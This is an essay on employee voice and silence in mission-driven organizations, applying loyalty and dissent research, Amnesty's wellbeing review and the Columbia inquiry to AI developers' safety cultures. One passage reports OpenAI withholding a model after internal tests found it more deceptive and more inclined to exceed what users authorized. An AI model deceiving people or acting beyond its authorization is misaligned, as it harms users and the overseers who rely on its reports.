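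*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time, training would stop automatically.

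These vetoes would be a real change from the Preparedness Framework, under which an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, may reject its advice. A burden of proof has little effect if the people who want to proceed also decide when they have met it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. A chief executive may also prefer a head of safety who is unlikely to use a veto, and a more perceptive person without one might catch more problems.

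By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It acknowledged that this slowed its releases. Its leaders then proposed that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek publication InfoCom, reports that they left open how to enforce this.

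### Whether a company rule helps a person speak

A rule like this should weaken the belief that people need solid data before they speak up. If the company has to show that a training run is safe, a researcher can ask which part of the safety case covers her worry. She can ask without proof, and her question is less accusatory than claiming that the run is dangerous. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's guidelines also include an item called "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and suggest why, so nobody stands out for speculating because everyone has to do it.

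The other four beliefs would probably survive. Senior managers hold the vetoes, so a junior researcher who notices a gap still has to tell her boss, go around him or bring it up in front of others. She might also be more reluctant than before, because more people may resent an objection that can stop a run colleagues have spent months preparing. If the rule doubles her chance of changing the decision but also doubles the penalty she expects, she is no more likely to speak up. Making managers answer for the safety case could either help or hurt. Some will look for problems early, while others will want a tidy document and be annoyed by a doubt that doesn't fit into it.

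Survey evidence suggests that changing the burden of proof would have a limited effect. Sherf and colleagues found that voice depends mostly on whether people think they can change something, and silence mostly on whether they feel safe. Changing the burden of proof mainly affects the first belief, so it may bring in more questions and suggestions without bringing out many of the concerns that people were afraid to raise.

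In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company acted on concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. The researchers had test results showing that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. The case shows that researchers with solid data could get a release cancelled, but staff may still believe that they need such data before speaking up.

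David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, left the company and argued that companies need to look past specific rules to their culture, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That response concerns how OpenAI handles its models and gives little information about what staff feel able to tell the company.

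Staff also learn from what happens to their colleagues. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that their former colleagues were "left guessing where the line is". According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what is allowed may fall back on the beliefs about authority they held before they joined.

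Managers can challenge those beliefs directly. Business Psychology, in a summary of Detert and Edmondson's research, advises them to discuss the unspoken rules openly, say that they want to know what people see, and reward those who tell them. At an AI developer, managers could ask before each training run what worries people have but cannot yet support with evidence. The summary adds that Detert is not optimistic that managers can or will follow this advice.

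## Experiments on loyalty, dissent and speaking up

A survey may find that loyal employees speak up more or less than their colleagues, but it cannot easily show that loyalty is the reason. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns some participants to think about loyalty and others to think about something else, so any difference in their later behavior is probably due to loyalty. But most participants are students or online workers who risk nothing by speaking up.

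### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, define whistleblowing as reporting someone's unethical behavior to a third party. They see it as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. Fairness means treating everyone alike, including wrongdoers one likes, while loyalty means favoring one's own group.

In one experiment, 142 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote three short essays. A randomly chosen group argued that being just matters more than being loyal, and the rest argued the opposite. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report seven offenses, which ranged from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who argued for justice averaged 4.98 and those who argued for loyalty averaged 4.47, a gap of about half a standard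 deviation (d = 0.47).

Because participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, Waytz and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 151 workers, that presented the essays and the ratings as two unrelated studies. The gap shrank but remained (4.67 against 4.30, d = 0.36). In both experiments, the essays made almost no difference when the imagined culprit was a stranger and the most difference when it was a friend or family member. In the first experiment, the average rating for reporting a close friend was 4.65 after the fairness essays and 3.96 after the loyalty essays. Colleagues at a research laboratory are often friends, so loyalty could have more influence there than in a workplace where people barely know each other.

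In a third experiment, which came closer to real behavior, 157 Mechanical Turk workers wrote about fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers and then typed out the numbers from 1 to 30 in words. Each then saw sloppy work that the researchers had made up and attributed to a previous participant. They rated whether this person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block him or her from future studies. The ratings averaged 4.36 among those who had written about fairness and 3.72 among those who had written about loyalty (d = 0.37). With an effect of that size, a random fairness writer would be more willing to report than a random loyalty writer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the essays had no effect.

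None of the experiments had a neutral group, so the fairness essays may have encouraged reporting, the loyalty essays may have discouraged it, or both. Waytz and colleagues also surveyed 83 people and found that those who ranked fairness above loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28), but how much people valued loyalty did not by itself predict willingness. Someone can value loyalty highly and still rank fairness above it. The experiments' samples were also small, about 75 people per condition, and the effects of brief writing tasks like these have often been hard to replicate.

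The workers also had nothing to lose by reporting, so the experiments show how loyalty affects the decision to report when there is no penalty for it. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets. They suggested that organizations could encourage whistleblowing by emphasizing fairness in mission statements and codes of ethics, though writing an essay about fairness may affect people more than reading a company's statement about it.

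### Loyalty among federal employees

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees rather than running an experiment. Of these employees, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the year before the survey. The paper mainly compared 1,764 who reported it to someone with authority with 1,312 who told nobody.

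The survey measured loyalty by asking how much a decision to report would be affected by worries such as harming the agency's reputation, damaging relationships with co-workers or seeming disloyal. A second measure, concern for others, covered commitment to public service and willingness to defend other people's rights. Each extra point of loyalty was associated with 12% lower odds of having reported, and each extra point of concern for others with 32% higher odds. Of the people in the comparison, 57% had reported. From that baseline, one more point of loyalty would correspond to a reporting rate of about 54%, and one more point of concern for others to about 64%. The loyalty result became marginal once Dungan and colleagues controlled for how frequent and how expensive the wrongdoing was, so the result for concern for others is more reliable.

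Fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether they had reported anything in real life. Hypothetical answers may therefore be a poor guide to why people stay silent. People also report wrongdoing less often than they say they would. Dungan and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange in which only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance.

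People who described past decisions may have adjusted their values to fit what they did. To guard against this, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 online workers about their values and workplaces before asking whether they would report a wrongdoer. Of 14 factors, only loyalty and concern for others predicted the answer. Yet the workers ranked concern for others 9th in importance and loyalty 11th, well behind fear of reprisal. Employees who say fear keeps them quiet may also be influenced by loyalty without realizing it. However, the question about reporting was again hypothetical, so the workers faced no real risk of reprisal.

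In the federal survey, agreement with the statement "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency" was statistically associated with concern for others, but not with worries about reputation and co-workers. Dungan and colleagues call the item ambiguous, and a single question is limited evidence. For mission-driven organizations, though, the result suggests that devotion to the organization's purpose is distinct from reluctance to embarrass its members, and the two may have opposite effects on speaking up.

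### Dissent from the most committed

Dominic Packer, a social psychologist, argued in 2008 that strong attachment to a group can lead to dissent. His normative conflict model, set out in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, distinguishes dissenters, who challenge a group norm because they want the group to change it, from disengaged members, who ignore the norm because they are distancing themselves from the group.

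Strongly attached members usually conform more than others, but the model predicts that they will conform less when they come to think a norm is harming the group. They find dissent uncomfortable but care enough about the group to accept the discomfort, whereas weakly attached members may see little point in arguing and disengage. On this account, the employees who argue hardest with a company's leaders may be among its most loyal, and an employee's silence may be a sign that they have stopped caring.

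Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested the model in four studies. In the first, people recalled disagreements within their groups, and strongly attached members said they had spoken up for the group's sake. Two of the others were experiments in which participants thought about how one of their group's norms could harm either the group or individuals. Strongly attached members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals.

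A devoted researcher who has worked through three weekends may not object on her own behalf, but she may well object if she thinks exhausted people are missing errors that will damage the project. Managers are therefore more likely to hear objections from committed staff if they ask how a plan could hurt the organization than if they ask whether anyone is unhappy with it. The pre-mortems in OpenAI's guidelines use much the same question.

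Early tests of the model used informal groups and groups formed around an opinion, where a dissenter cannot lose a salary. Dahling and Gutworth tested it at work in *Loyal rebels* (2017), which they note is a harder test because managers hold deviant behavior against people in personnel decisions. They measured constructive deviance, which means breaking an organization's rules to benefit the organization. Among working adults, those who identified strongly with their organization did more of it only when a conflict over norms caused them a lot of psychological discomfort. But an employee can break a bad rule without telling anyone that the rule is bad, and her managers may never find out.

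### Two predictions about committed staff

The two lines of research support opposite predictions about the employees who care most. The table shows what each implies for a strongly committed researcher at an AI developer.

| What she has noticed | If loyalty restrains her | If the normative conflict model is right |
|---|---|---|
| A friend hid a failed test | silent, to protect the friend | speaks if she thinks it endangers the group |
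| Managers cut testing short, and she thinks this will damage the company | silent, to protect its reputation | speaks |
| Managers cut testing short, and she thinks the company must do this to survive | silent | silent |
| A product harms outsiders but not the company | silent | silent |

The predictions differ only when she thinks that staying silent would harm the group. Waytz and colleagues could hardly have detected this possibility, because their essay questions set loyalty against justice from the start. Packer and Chasteen studied disagreement with a norm, which need not get any particular person into trouble. Both results could be correct, since the first row is closest to what Waytz and colleagues tested and the second to what Packer and Chasteen did.

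In the last row, neither kind of attachment gives her a reason to speak, although concern for others might. A mission to protect the public could change this, because a product that harms the public would also damage the company's purpose. Her case would then be closer to the second row, provided she sees that this particular product damages the mission. If she accepts an executive's argument that a delay would damage the mission more, she is in the third row, and her commitment becomes a reason to keep quiet.

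Other experiments also suggest that the meaning of loyalty matters. Dungan and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, in which reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behavior, the opposite of what the essays suggest. As a possible explanation, Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that a whistleblower often has to choose between loyalty to a narrow group, such as a team, and loyalty to a wider group that includes it. Their research indicates that the choice depends on how abstractly people think about the situation, and they suggest that drawing attention to the wider group could remove some barriers to reporting.

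*The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* reports a similar result for dissent from two earlier experiments. When participants thought abstractly, which favors long-term goals, strongly attached members were more willing to dissent than weakly attached ones. People with a Friday deadline in mind may instead think concretely and favor short-term goals. If so, a company's most committed staff will raise fewer objections in the week before a launch, when the company most needs to hear them.

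Commitment also affects how people respond to dissent. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of dissent within a political party, reviews evidence for the "black sheep effect", in which the people most attached to a group often react most harshly to members who deviate from it. A company whose employees believe strongly in its mission could therefore have more people willing to dissent and also more people willing to punish them.

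Punishment for dissent may depend on whose side the dissenter seems to be taking. In experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis reported in *Social Identity and Dissent*, participants punished a member of their own side more heavily when the member's deviation matched the other side's position, especially if they were strongly attached to their side. Staff at an AI developer might similarly tolerate criticism that sounds like their own ideals but turn against a colleague who repeats a point made by the company's public critics, even if the point is correct. Politics may well produce stronger feelings than work does, but colleagues are more likely than political opponents to share an office or influence each other's pay.

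### When everyone already knows

Committed members of a group may also stay silent if each expects someone else to speak. Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala named this the voice bystander effect, after people's tendency to help less in an emergency when others are present. The University of Maryland's business school summarizes their three studies (Maryland Smith, 2019). In the first, a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought their co-workers also knew about. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults supported the same conclusion.

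The results held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe to speak and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. So a team with high psychological safety and an attentive boss can still leave an open secret unreported. The effect is also less likely to be peculiar to the laboratory, because it appeared among students, working adults and employees at a real company. But the electronics study was not an experiment, and people may have known about each other's silence because the problems were trivial or hopeless.

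A little game theory shows how a group can do worse than one person. Suppose that a single report is enough, that the expected benefit of someone making it is 10, and that the expected cost to whoever makes it is 6. A person who knows that she alone has noticed the problem will report it, because 10 is more than 6. If two people have noticed, each would prefer the other to take the risk. Neither has a reason to change her behavior when

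10 × the chance that nobody else reports = 6

The chance that the other person stays silent must then be 60%, so both stay silent 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). When five people know, the same condition gives each person only a 12% chance of reporting, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 53%.

| People who know | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
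| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | 12% | 53% |
| 10 | 6% | 57% |

The calculation assumes that a second report adds nothing. This is reasonable for a failed test that anyone can look up, but much less so for a disputed judgment, where five people may be more persuasive than one. It also assumes that nobody has a specific duty to report. If a team assigns that duty to one member for each test, she can no longer assume that it is someone else's job, and her colleagues can ask her whether she has reported. An open secret can be even harder to challenge when people publicly defend a rule they privately dislike, as participants in other experiments have done.

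### How managers receive an objection

Ethan Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) compared how managers respond to challenging voice, which questions how an organization does things, and supportive voice, which defends or refines existing practices. In both field and experimental studies, managers rated people who used challenging voice as worse performers than those who used supportive voice, and were less likely to endorse their ideas. Managers tended to see the challengers as more threatening and less loyal, which helped explain the lower ratings.

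This complicates Packer's account, because an employee may object out of loyalty to the company while her manager takes the objection as a lack of loyalty. "We should not launch this model" is challenging voice in nearly any form, while "we should add a test after launch" can sound supportive. If managers react this way at an AI developer, staff will learn to suggest improvements to a plan but not to voice doubts about the plan itself. The choice between moral and economic language may also affect how managers respond. A poor rating is a much smaller penalty than dismissal, but it is harder to notice or prove, and a manager can give one while sincerely believing that he welcomes criticism.

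According to Maryland Smith (2021), managers tend to respond worse to ideas that employees raise in public than to similar ideas raised in private, partly because they worry about their own image. Their reactions also depend on how well they get on with the employee. The belief that one should never embarrass the boss in front of others therefore has some basis beyond prejudice from earlier jobs. The belief does harm when the people with useful outside knowledge aren't close to the manager and have no easy way to speak privately.

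People can exaggerate a penalty even when it is real. Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* describes research in which Americans overestimated the social cost of disagreeing with their own political party. When many people make this mistake, the party looks more united than it is. Unlike managers, friends in the same party do not set one another's pay, so the finding may not apply to speaking up to a manager, but it could apply to fear of colleagues' disapproval.

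### Raising psychological safety, and what teams do with it

The most realistic test of a remedy is a randomized trial at Novartis, a large pharmaceutical company, with more than 1,000 teams and about 7,000 employees. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe report it in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (2022). They asked randomly chosen managers to change their regular one-to-one meetings with staff, for example by paying more attention to each person's needs. This attention raised psychological safety.

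The trial has two advantages over the other experiments: it studied real employees and their managers, and it assigned the treatment at random, so the result does not depend on good managers also having happier teams. It shows that a company can influence psychological safety through ordinary management, without a new policy or a reporting hotline. But the employees reported in surveys how safe they felt, and those who feel safer with their own manager may not feel safer with senior executives.

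Greater psychological safety does not always improve conduct. In *Thick as Thieves*, Pearsall and Ellis (2011) studied 126 student teams that had an opportunity to cheat. Teams with a more utilitarian outlook, meaning that members judged actions more by results than by rules, were more likely to behave unethically, especially when psychological safety was high. Pearsall and Ellis measured psychological safety rather than assigning it at random, so they cannot show that it caused the cheating. The teams also faced only the stakes of a student exercise.

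The explanation is still plausible. Before a team can cheat together, one member has to suggest it, which is risky if the others might disapprove. At an AI developer, someone who thinks the mission justifies cutting corners may feel as free to propose skipping a test as a colleague does to object. The team might discuss the proposal frankly, agree to skip the test, and still score high on a survey of psychological safety. The company would need someone outside the team to check that the test was run.

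## Field studies and accident inquiries in mission-driven organizations

Unlike most experiments on dissent, field studies and accident inquiries cover people whose careers are at stake, often in organizations they care about deeply. But researchers have much less control over what they observe.

### Work as a calling

Many zookeepers feel that they were meant to look after animals. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) examined how this sense of calling affects keepers' relationship with their work. They interviewed US zookeepers, developed hypotheses from the interviews, and tested them in a survey of keepers from 157 zoos in the US and Canada. The keepers' idea of a calling was closer to that of the Protestant reformers, who saw work as a duty, than to more recent accounts.

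Zookeepers with a sense of calling identified strongly with their occupation and found it meaningful. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, personal time and comfort for it. This leaves them open to exploitation, because an employer has little reason to pay more to people who will stay anyway. But they also held their zoo to a higher standard. Someone who accepts a poor salary for the sake of the animals may be much less willing to accept cuts to spending on the animals' care. That would fit the normative conflict model, in which committed members object to what they think harms the group.

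The study suggests that people with a calling hold their organization to a high standard and so will find more to object to, but not that they will raise those objections with managers. The survey also could not assign callings at random, so a zoo that treats its animals well might strengthen its keepers' sense of calling, rather than the other way round.

BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* extends the point to any organization with strong values, where a sense of calling "can complicate things". Researchers at AI developers earn a lot and can usually find another job, so they are more likely to sacrifice evenings, weekends and outside friendships than income.

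### Values as a standard for judging leaders

A company that announces strong values also gives its staff a standard by which to judge its leaders. *When Company Values Backfire* (Edmondson and Cha, 2002) describes how this went wrong for the chief executive of a small advertising firm. According to the blog Adam Smith, Esq., he preached openness, diversity, unpretentiousness and a sense of community. When he decided to expand the firm, his staff thought he was motivated by greed. CFO, a publication for finance executives, reports that his once close-knit employees came to see him as a hypocrite.

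Misunderstandings like this can arise without bad intentions, because words such as "community" are vague and employees fill in the details themselves. One employee might take "community" to mean that the firm will stay small enough for everyone to know each other, though the chief executive never promised that. When he hires 20 more people, she thinks he has broken his word, while he sees no conflict with what he said. If the firm had talked less about its values, she might have treated the expansion as an ordinary business decision.

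The chief executive cannot correct the misunderstanding if he doesn't know about it, so Edmondson and Cha advise leaders to invite discussion and seek honest feedback. The advice is sensible but may come too late for an employee who has already decided that her boss is a hypocrite. She will expect him to listen politely and change nothing, so she stays silent out of resignation rather than fear.

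The case covers only one small firm, so it can show how values backfire but not how often. An outsider would also struggle to establish that the staff were wrong about their boss's motives. A chief executive accused of greed will nearly always say he expanded for the good of the firm, and sometimes he will be wrong about his own motives.

### Silence for the sake of the cause

The human rights organization Amnesty International provides much more evidence about a workforce devoted to a cause. It commissioned outside reviews after two staff members died by suicide in 2018. One, Gaëtan Mootoo, left a note making clear that work pressures had played a major part. A separate review found no evidence that work contributed to the other death. Consultants from the KonTerra Group then examined conditions at Amnesty's International Secretariat. Their report, *Amnesty International Staff Wellbeing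 Review* (Avula, McKay and Galland, 2019), draws on a survey offered to all 680 staff there, of whom 475 (70%) took part, and on close to 100 hours of interviews with 75 people, including 13 former employees.

In the survey of this organization, which exists to challenge governments, 49% said they did not feel able to ask questions that challenge the status quo, while 44% said they did. Another 41 people skipped the question, and 205 employees did not take the survey. Depending on how those people felt, between 31% and 67% of all employees did not feel able to ask such questions.

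The interviews and e-mails help explain why. One employee wrote that staff wanted justice for how Amnesty had treated them, but that many committed people had kept silent to avoid damaging its reputation or its work. This is a clear example of prosocial silence. Another employee described a "martyrdom culture" in which people sacrificed their wellbeing because the work was so important. Many staff also believed that some managers used the mission to dismiss complaints, on the grounds that employees should be grateful to work at Amnesty.

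Devotion also made it harder for staff to leave Amnesty. Avula and colleagues report that a significant number did not want to leave, or felt unable to, even when they faced bullying or discrimination. Managers who bullied staff therefore ran less risk than usual of losing them, and Avula and colleagues concluded that the staff's attachment had amounted to tacitly condoning the abuse.

Amnesty had formal channels for complaints, including SafeCall, an outside hotline that accepted anonymous reports. A substantial group of staff would not use it because they expected nothing useful to happen or feared being targeted afterwards. One employee said the human resources department had several times passed what staff told it directly to their managers. A manager appointed by the Secretary General handled grievances, so staff with a complaint about senior leaders had to trust a process those leaders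 controlled.

Leaders and staff mistrusted each other. James Laddie, a lawyer who investigated Mootoo's death, found that senior leaders had developed a "bunker mentality" during a restructuring that moved many jobs from London to regional offices. They tended to dismiss the concerns of long-serving employees as the gripes of "old-timers". In his view, staff relied on instinct rather than evidence when they attributed bad intentions to the leaders. Yet almost everyone he spoke to supported the aim of the restructuring and objected only to how the leaders had carried it out. As at the advertising firm, people who disagreed about a decision had come to judge character.

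Amnesty's management probably contributed to its problems, which its mission does not fully explain. When Avula and colleagues asked staff to choose their five main sources of stress from a list of 38, 34% chose conflicting priorities, 32% a heavy workload, and 15% being unable to voice opinions without fear of retribution. Everybody at the Secretariat worked for the same cause, yet some employees said they could talk openly with their managers. The assessors had reviewed more than five similar organizations in the previous five years, and Amnesty had by far the most reports of severe burnout.

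The interviews probably overrepresented unhappy people. A committee that included Amnesty directors, a senior manager and a union representative suggested the first interviewees, who recommended others, and some people volunteered. The survey is a better guide to how common the problems were. The criticism also convinced the new Secretary General, Kumi Naidoo. Amnesty International Canada quotes him calling the findings deeply troubling, and Quartz's *Seven bosses resign after review of Amnesty’s toxic workplace culture* reports that he would hire the consultancy Deloitte to help managers act on them. Naidoo may have found the review easier to accept because his predecessor had commissioned it.

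### How NASA's engineers lost their pictures

Amnesty's staff mostly withheld complaints about how the organization treated them. NASA engineers, by contrast, were worried about the safety of seven astronauts and raised that concern over several days.

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. *Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) uses the strike as an example of a sign that may or may not foretell a catastrophe. Edmondson and colleagues have used the term "recovery window" for the time in which people can still respond to such a sign. For Columbia it lasted at most 16 days. On February 1, hot air entered the wing through a hole the foam had made, and the shuttle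 broke up on its way home, killing the crew.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three attempts to get pictures of the wing from the US military, which could photograph the shuttle in orbit:

- On January 17, Bob Page, who led the group reviewing the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for images.
- On January 21, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin at NASA what it would take to get them. White's own employees had raised the concern.
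- The same day, the Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers analyzing the strike, had its co-chair Rodney Rocha request images. He wrote to a manager in his own engineering division, partly because the managers running the mission had taken little part in the team's work.

Hale and Austin both called the military, which began planning on January 22 to take the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers took the cancellation as a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to the one from Page's group.

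This could happen without anyone being hostile. Rocha's request went through a channel that made it look like an engineer's wish rather than an operational need, and Ham's question reached only people who had not made a request. According to notes the Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained, Ham also said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. She worried that turning the shuttle would interrupt its experiments. But the Board found no evidence that anyone tried to find out how good the pictures would be or how much trouble taking them would cause.

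### Asked to prove that the shuttle was unsafe

After the cancellation, a manager at United Space Alliance told the Debris Assessment Team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when engineers normally have to prove that a situation is safe. The managers held a request for a photograph to a standard suited to cancelling a mission, though by the earlier threshold calculation a photograph needs far less evidence.

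The engineers had spoken up, but from this point they mostly held back, as the record of the next ten days shows.

| Date | Occasion | What people held back |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | After the team's second meeting | Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it. |
| January 23 | Call from Mission Operations | A colleague offered to pursue images through another channel, and Rocha declined. |
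| January 23 | The team's third meeting | Engineers considered a slide supporting their request for images, then dropped it. |
| January 24 | Mission Management Team | Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis or sought minority views. |
| January 27 | Meeting with an engineering manager | The engineers agreed that there was no safety issue. Most still wanted images but had given up trying to justify them. |
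| By January 31 | Landing simulations | An engineer shared his worst results with only a few people and his favorable results more widely. |

The meeting on January 24 shows how engineers' doubts can get lost when a manager summarizes them for senior managers. At 7 a.m., so many engineers came to the team's briefing that some lined the hallway. The team told Don McCormack, a manager in the mission's engineering support group, that they had found no threat to the flight but that many uncertainties remained. An hour later, he summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham's questions were about whether the damage would mean anything more than repairs after landing. When Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, gave his view, people listening by telephone said they could not hear him.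 Ham repeated it for them, asked whether there were questions, and moved on. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

Managers relied heavily on Schomburg, who thought the damage was a maintenance issue. He was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, where the foam had made the hole. The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* describes this as a general tendency for people to become attached to their first view and look for experts who will confirm it.

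Rocha's unsent e-mail quoted a slogan from NASA's safety posters, "If it's not safe, say so". He later explained that he had not sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Other engineers said that their peers and managers might ridicule them if they pressed the point. Both explanations match the unspoken rules about speaking up that Detert and Edmondson found in other workplaces.

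NASA also employed safety staff to ask awkward questions, but they attended the meetings without challenging the analysis. NASA's most senior safety official left the decision about images to the shuttle's managers. NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, before the board looked into this, that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

The engineers' own analysis had found no threat to the flight, so they were not hiding knowledge that the shuttle was doomed. A computer model called Crater had predicted damage deeper than the thickness of a tile, but they discounted this because the model usually exaggerated. However, the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris Boeing had used to calibrate the model. Senior managers did not learn how little the engineers trusted their reassuring answer. An organization that asks staff only for their conclusions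 will miss this kind of silence, since every engineer at the meeting on January 27 could truthfully say they agreed with the conclusion.

Before Columbia, NASA had lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The commission that investigated described an ineffective "silent safety" system and called for an independent safety office. NASA created an office, but its safety staff still depended on funding from the programs they were supposed to check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced both losses to the failure of NASA's organizational system.

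### Hindsight and selection

The Board knew how the flight had ended, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. It counted eight "missed opportunities" in addition to the three requests. To a manager in January 2003, several of these would have looked like routine messages about a problem that earlier flights had survived. Foam had hit shuttles many times, usually causing damage that only needed repair. How much the pictures would have helped is also uncertain. While the inquiry was still under way, Furniss wrote on the aviation site FlightGlobal that nobody knew whether they would have changed the outcome.

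Inquiries also select cases in which something went wrong, and successful flights do not get seven-month inquiries. If engineers had withheld doubts before eight out of ten accidents, but also before eight out of ten successful flights, their silence would not help to predict accidents. Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, made a similar point about NASA as a whole. In *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com article, he says that a report on all the good things NASA does would have been thicker than his own.

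Some of the evidence against NASA predates the Columbia accident. In 1999, after several close calls, an assessment team found that communication was not flowing up from the shop floor. In 2002, a task force worried that some procedures made it harder for workers to report safety concerns anonymously. It also noted that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to stop a critical part of a mission. These warnings make it less likely that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board invented a communication problem to explain the disaster. But the Board chose which old reports to emphasize, and it acknowledges that a safety panel gave a major reorganization of the shuttle program a passing grade in 1996.

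The logs, e-mails and meeting transcripts are the strongest part of the record because they show what people did at the time. The engineers' reasons for staying silent are less certain because they gave them after seven people had died, when fear of ridicule was easier to admit than lack of concern. Managers had a similar motive to say that nobody had told them.

The other cases have selection problems of their own. Amnesty commissioned its review after two deaths, and the advertising firm is interesting to write about because its leader's good intentions ended badly. A firm whose staff shared its values and stayed content would attract less attention. Only the zookeeper study did not start from a disaster or a scandal, and it measured attitudes rather than what people told their managers.

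None of these studies compares similar organizations with and without a mission. A bank that moved its offices too quickly might create as much mistrust as Amnesty did, and a request for photographs could easily get lost at a large manufacturer with a deadline. To isolate the effect of a mission, researchers would need to compare organizations with similar risks and managers but different levels of staff belief in the purpose. The existing cases can show how a mission might keep people quiet, but not whether silence is more common in mission-driven organizations.

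### Mechanisms that recur

At both Amnesty and NASA, people spoke up early and fell silent after they concluded that it made no difference. Amnesty's staff felt that the consultation on the restructuring was a "tick box exercise", and many later distrusted every channel they were offered. NASA's engineers were refused the pictures they asked for, and then turned down further chances to ask. A leader who remembers the early objections may sincerely believe that staff still speak freely.

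Official encouragement to speak up also did little by itself. Amnesty's hotline and NASA's posters and safety staff gave people little confidence that a concern would reach someone willing to act on it. At Amnesty and the advertising firm, staff came to doubt their leaders' motives as well as their decisions, which would make trying again to persuade those leaders seem even less worthwhile.

The effects of devotion itself are harder to find in these cases. The zookeepers and Amnesty's staff put up with conditions that might have driven other people away, but Amnesty is the only case with direct evidence that people kept quiet to protect the cause. NASA's engineers may have kept quiet partly out of loyalty to spaceflight, though the reasons they gave were the chain of command and the fear of looking foolish, which people also give in organizations without a mission.

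## What AI company staff say in surveys and to reporters

No published study appears to have measured psychological safety inside a frontier AI developer with a validated scale, such as the seven statements Edmondson used with manufacturing teams, so nobody can say whether staff at these companies are more or less afraid to speak up than nurses or engineers. The evidence comes from a few surveys, some private interviews, and employees who talked to reporters, mostly anonymously.

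### Surveys of AI workers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin to promote whistleblower protection at AI companies, runs the survey most relevant to this topic. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns they know about, what stops people from raising those concerns, and how their companies evaluate them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and has promised a report. No results seem to be public yet.

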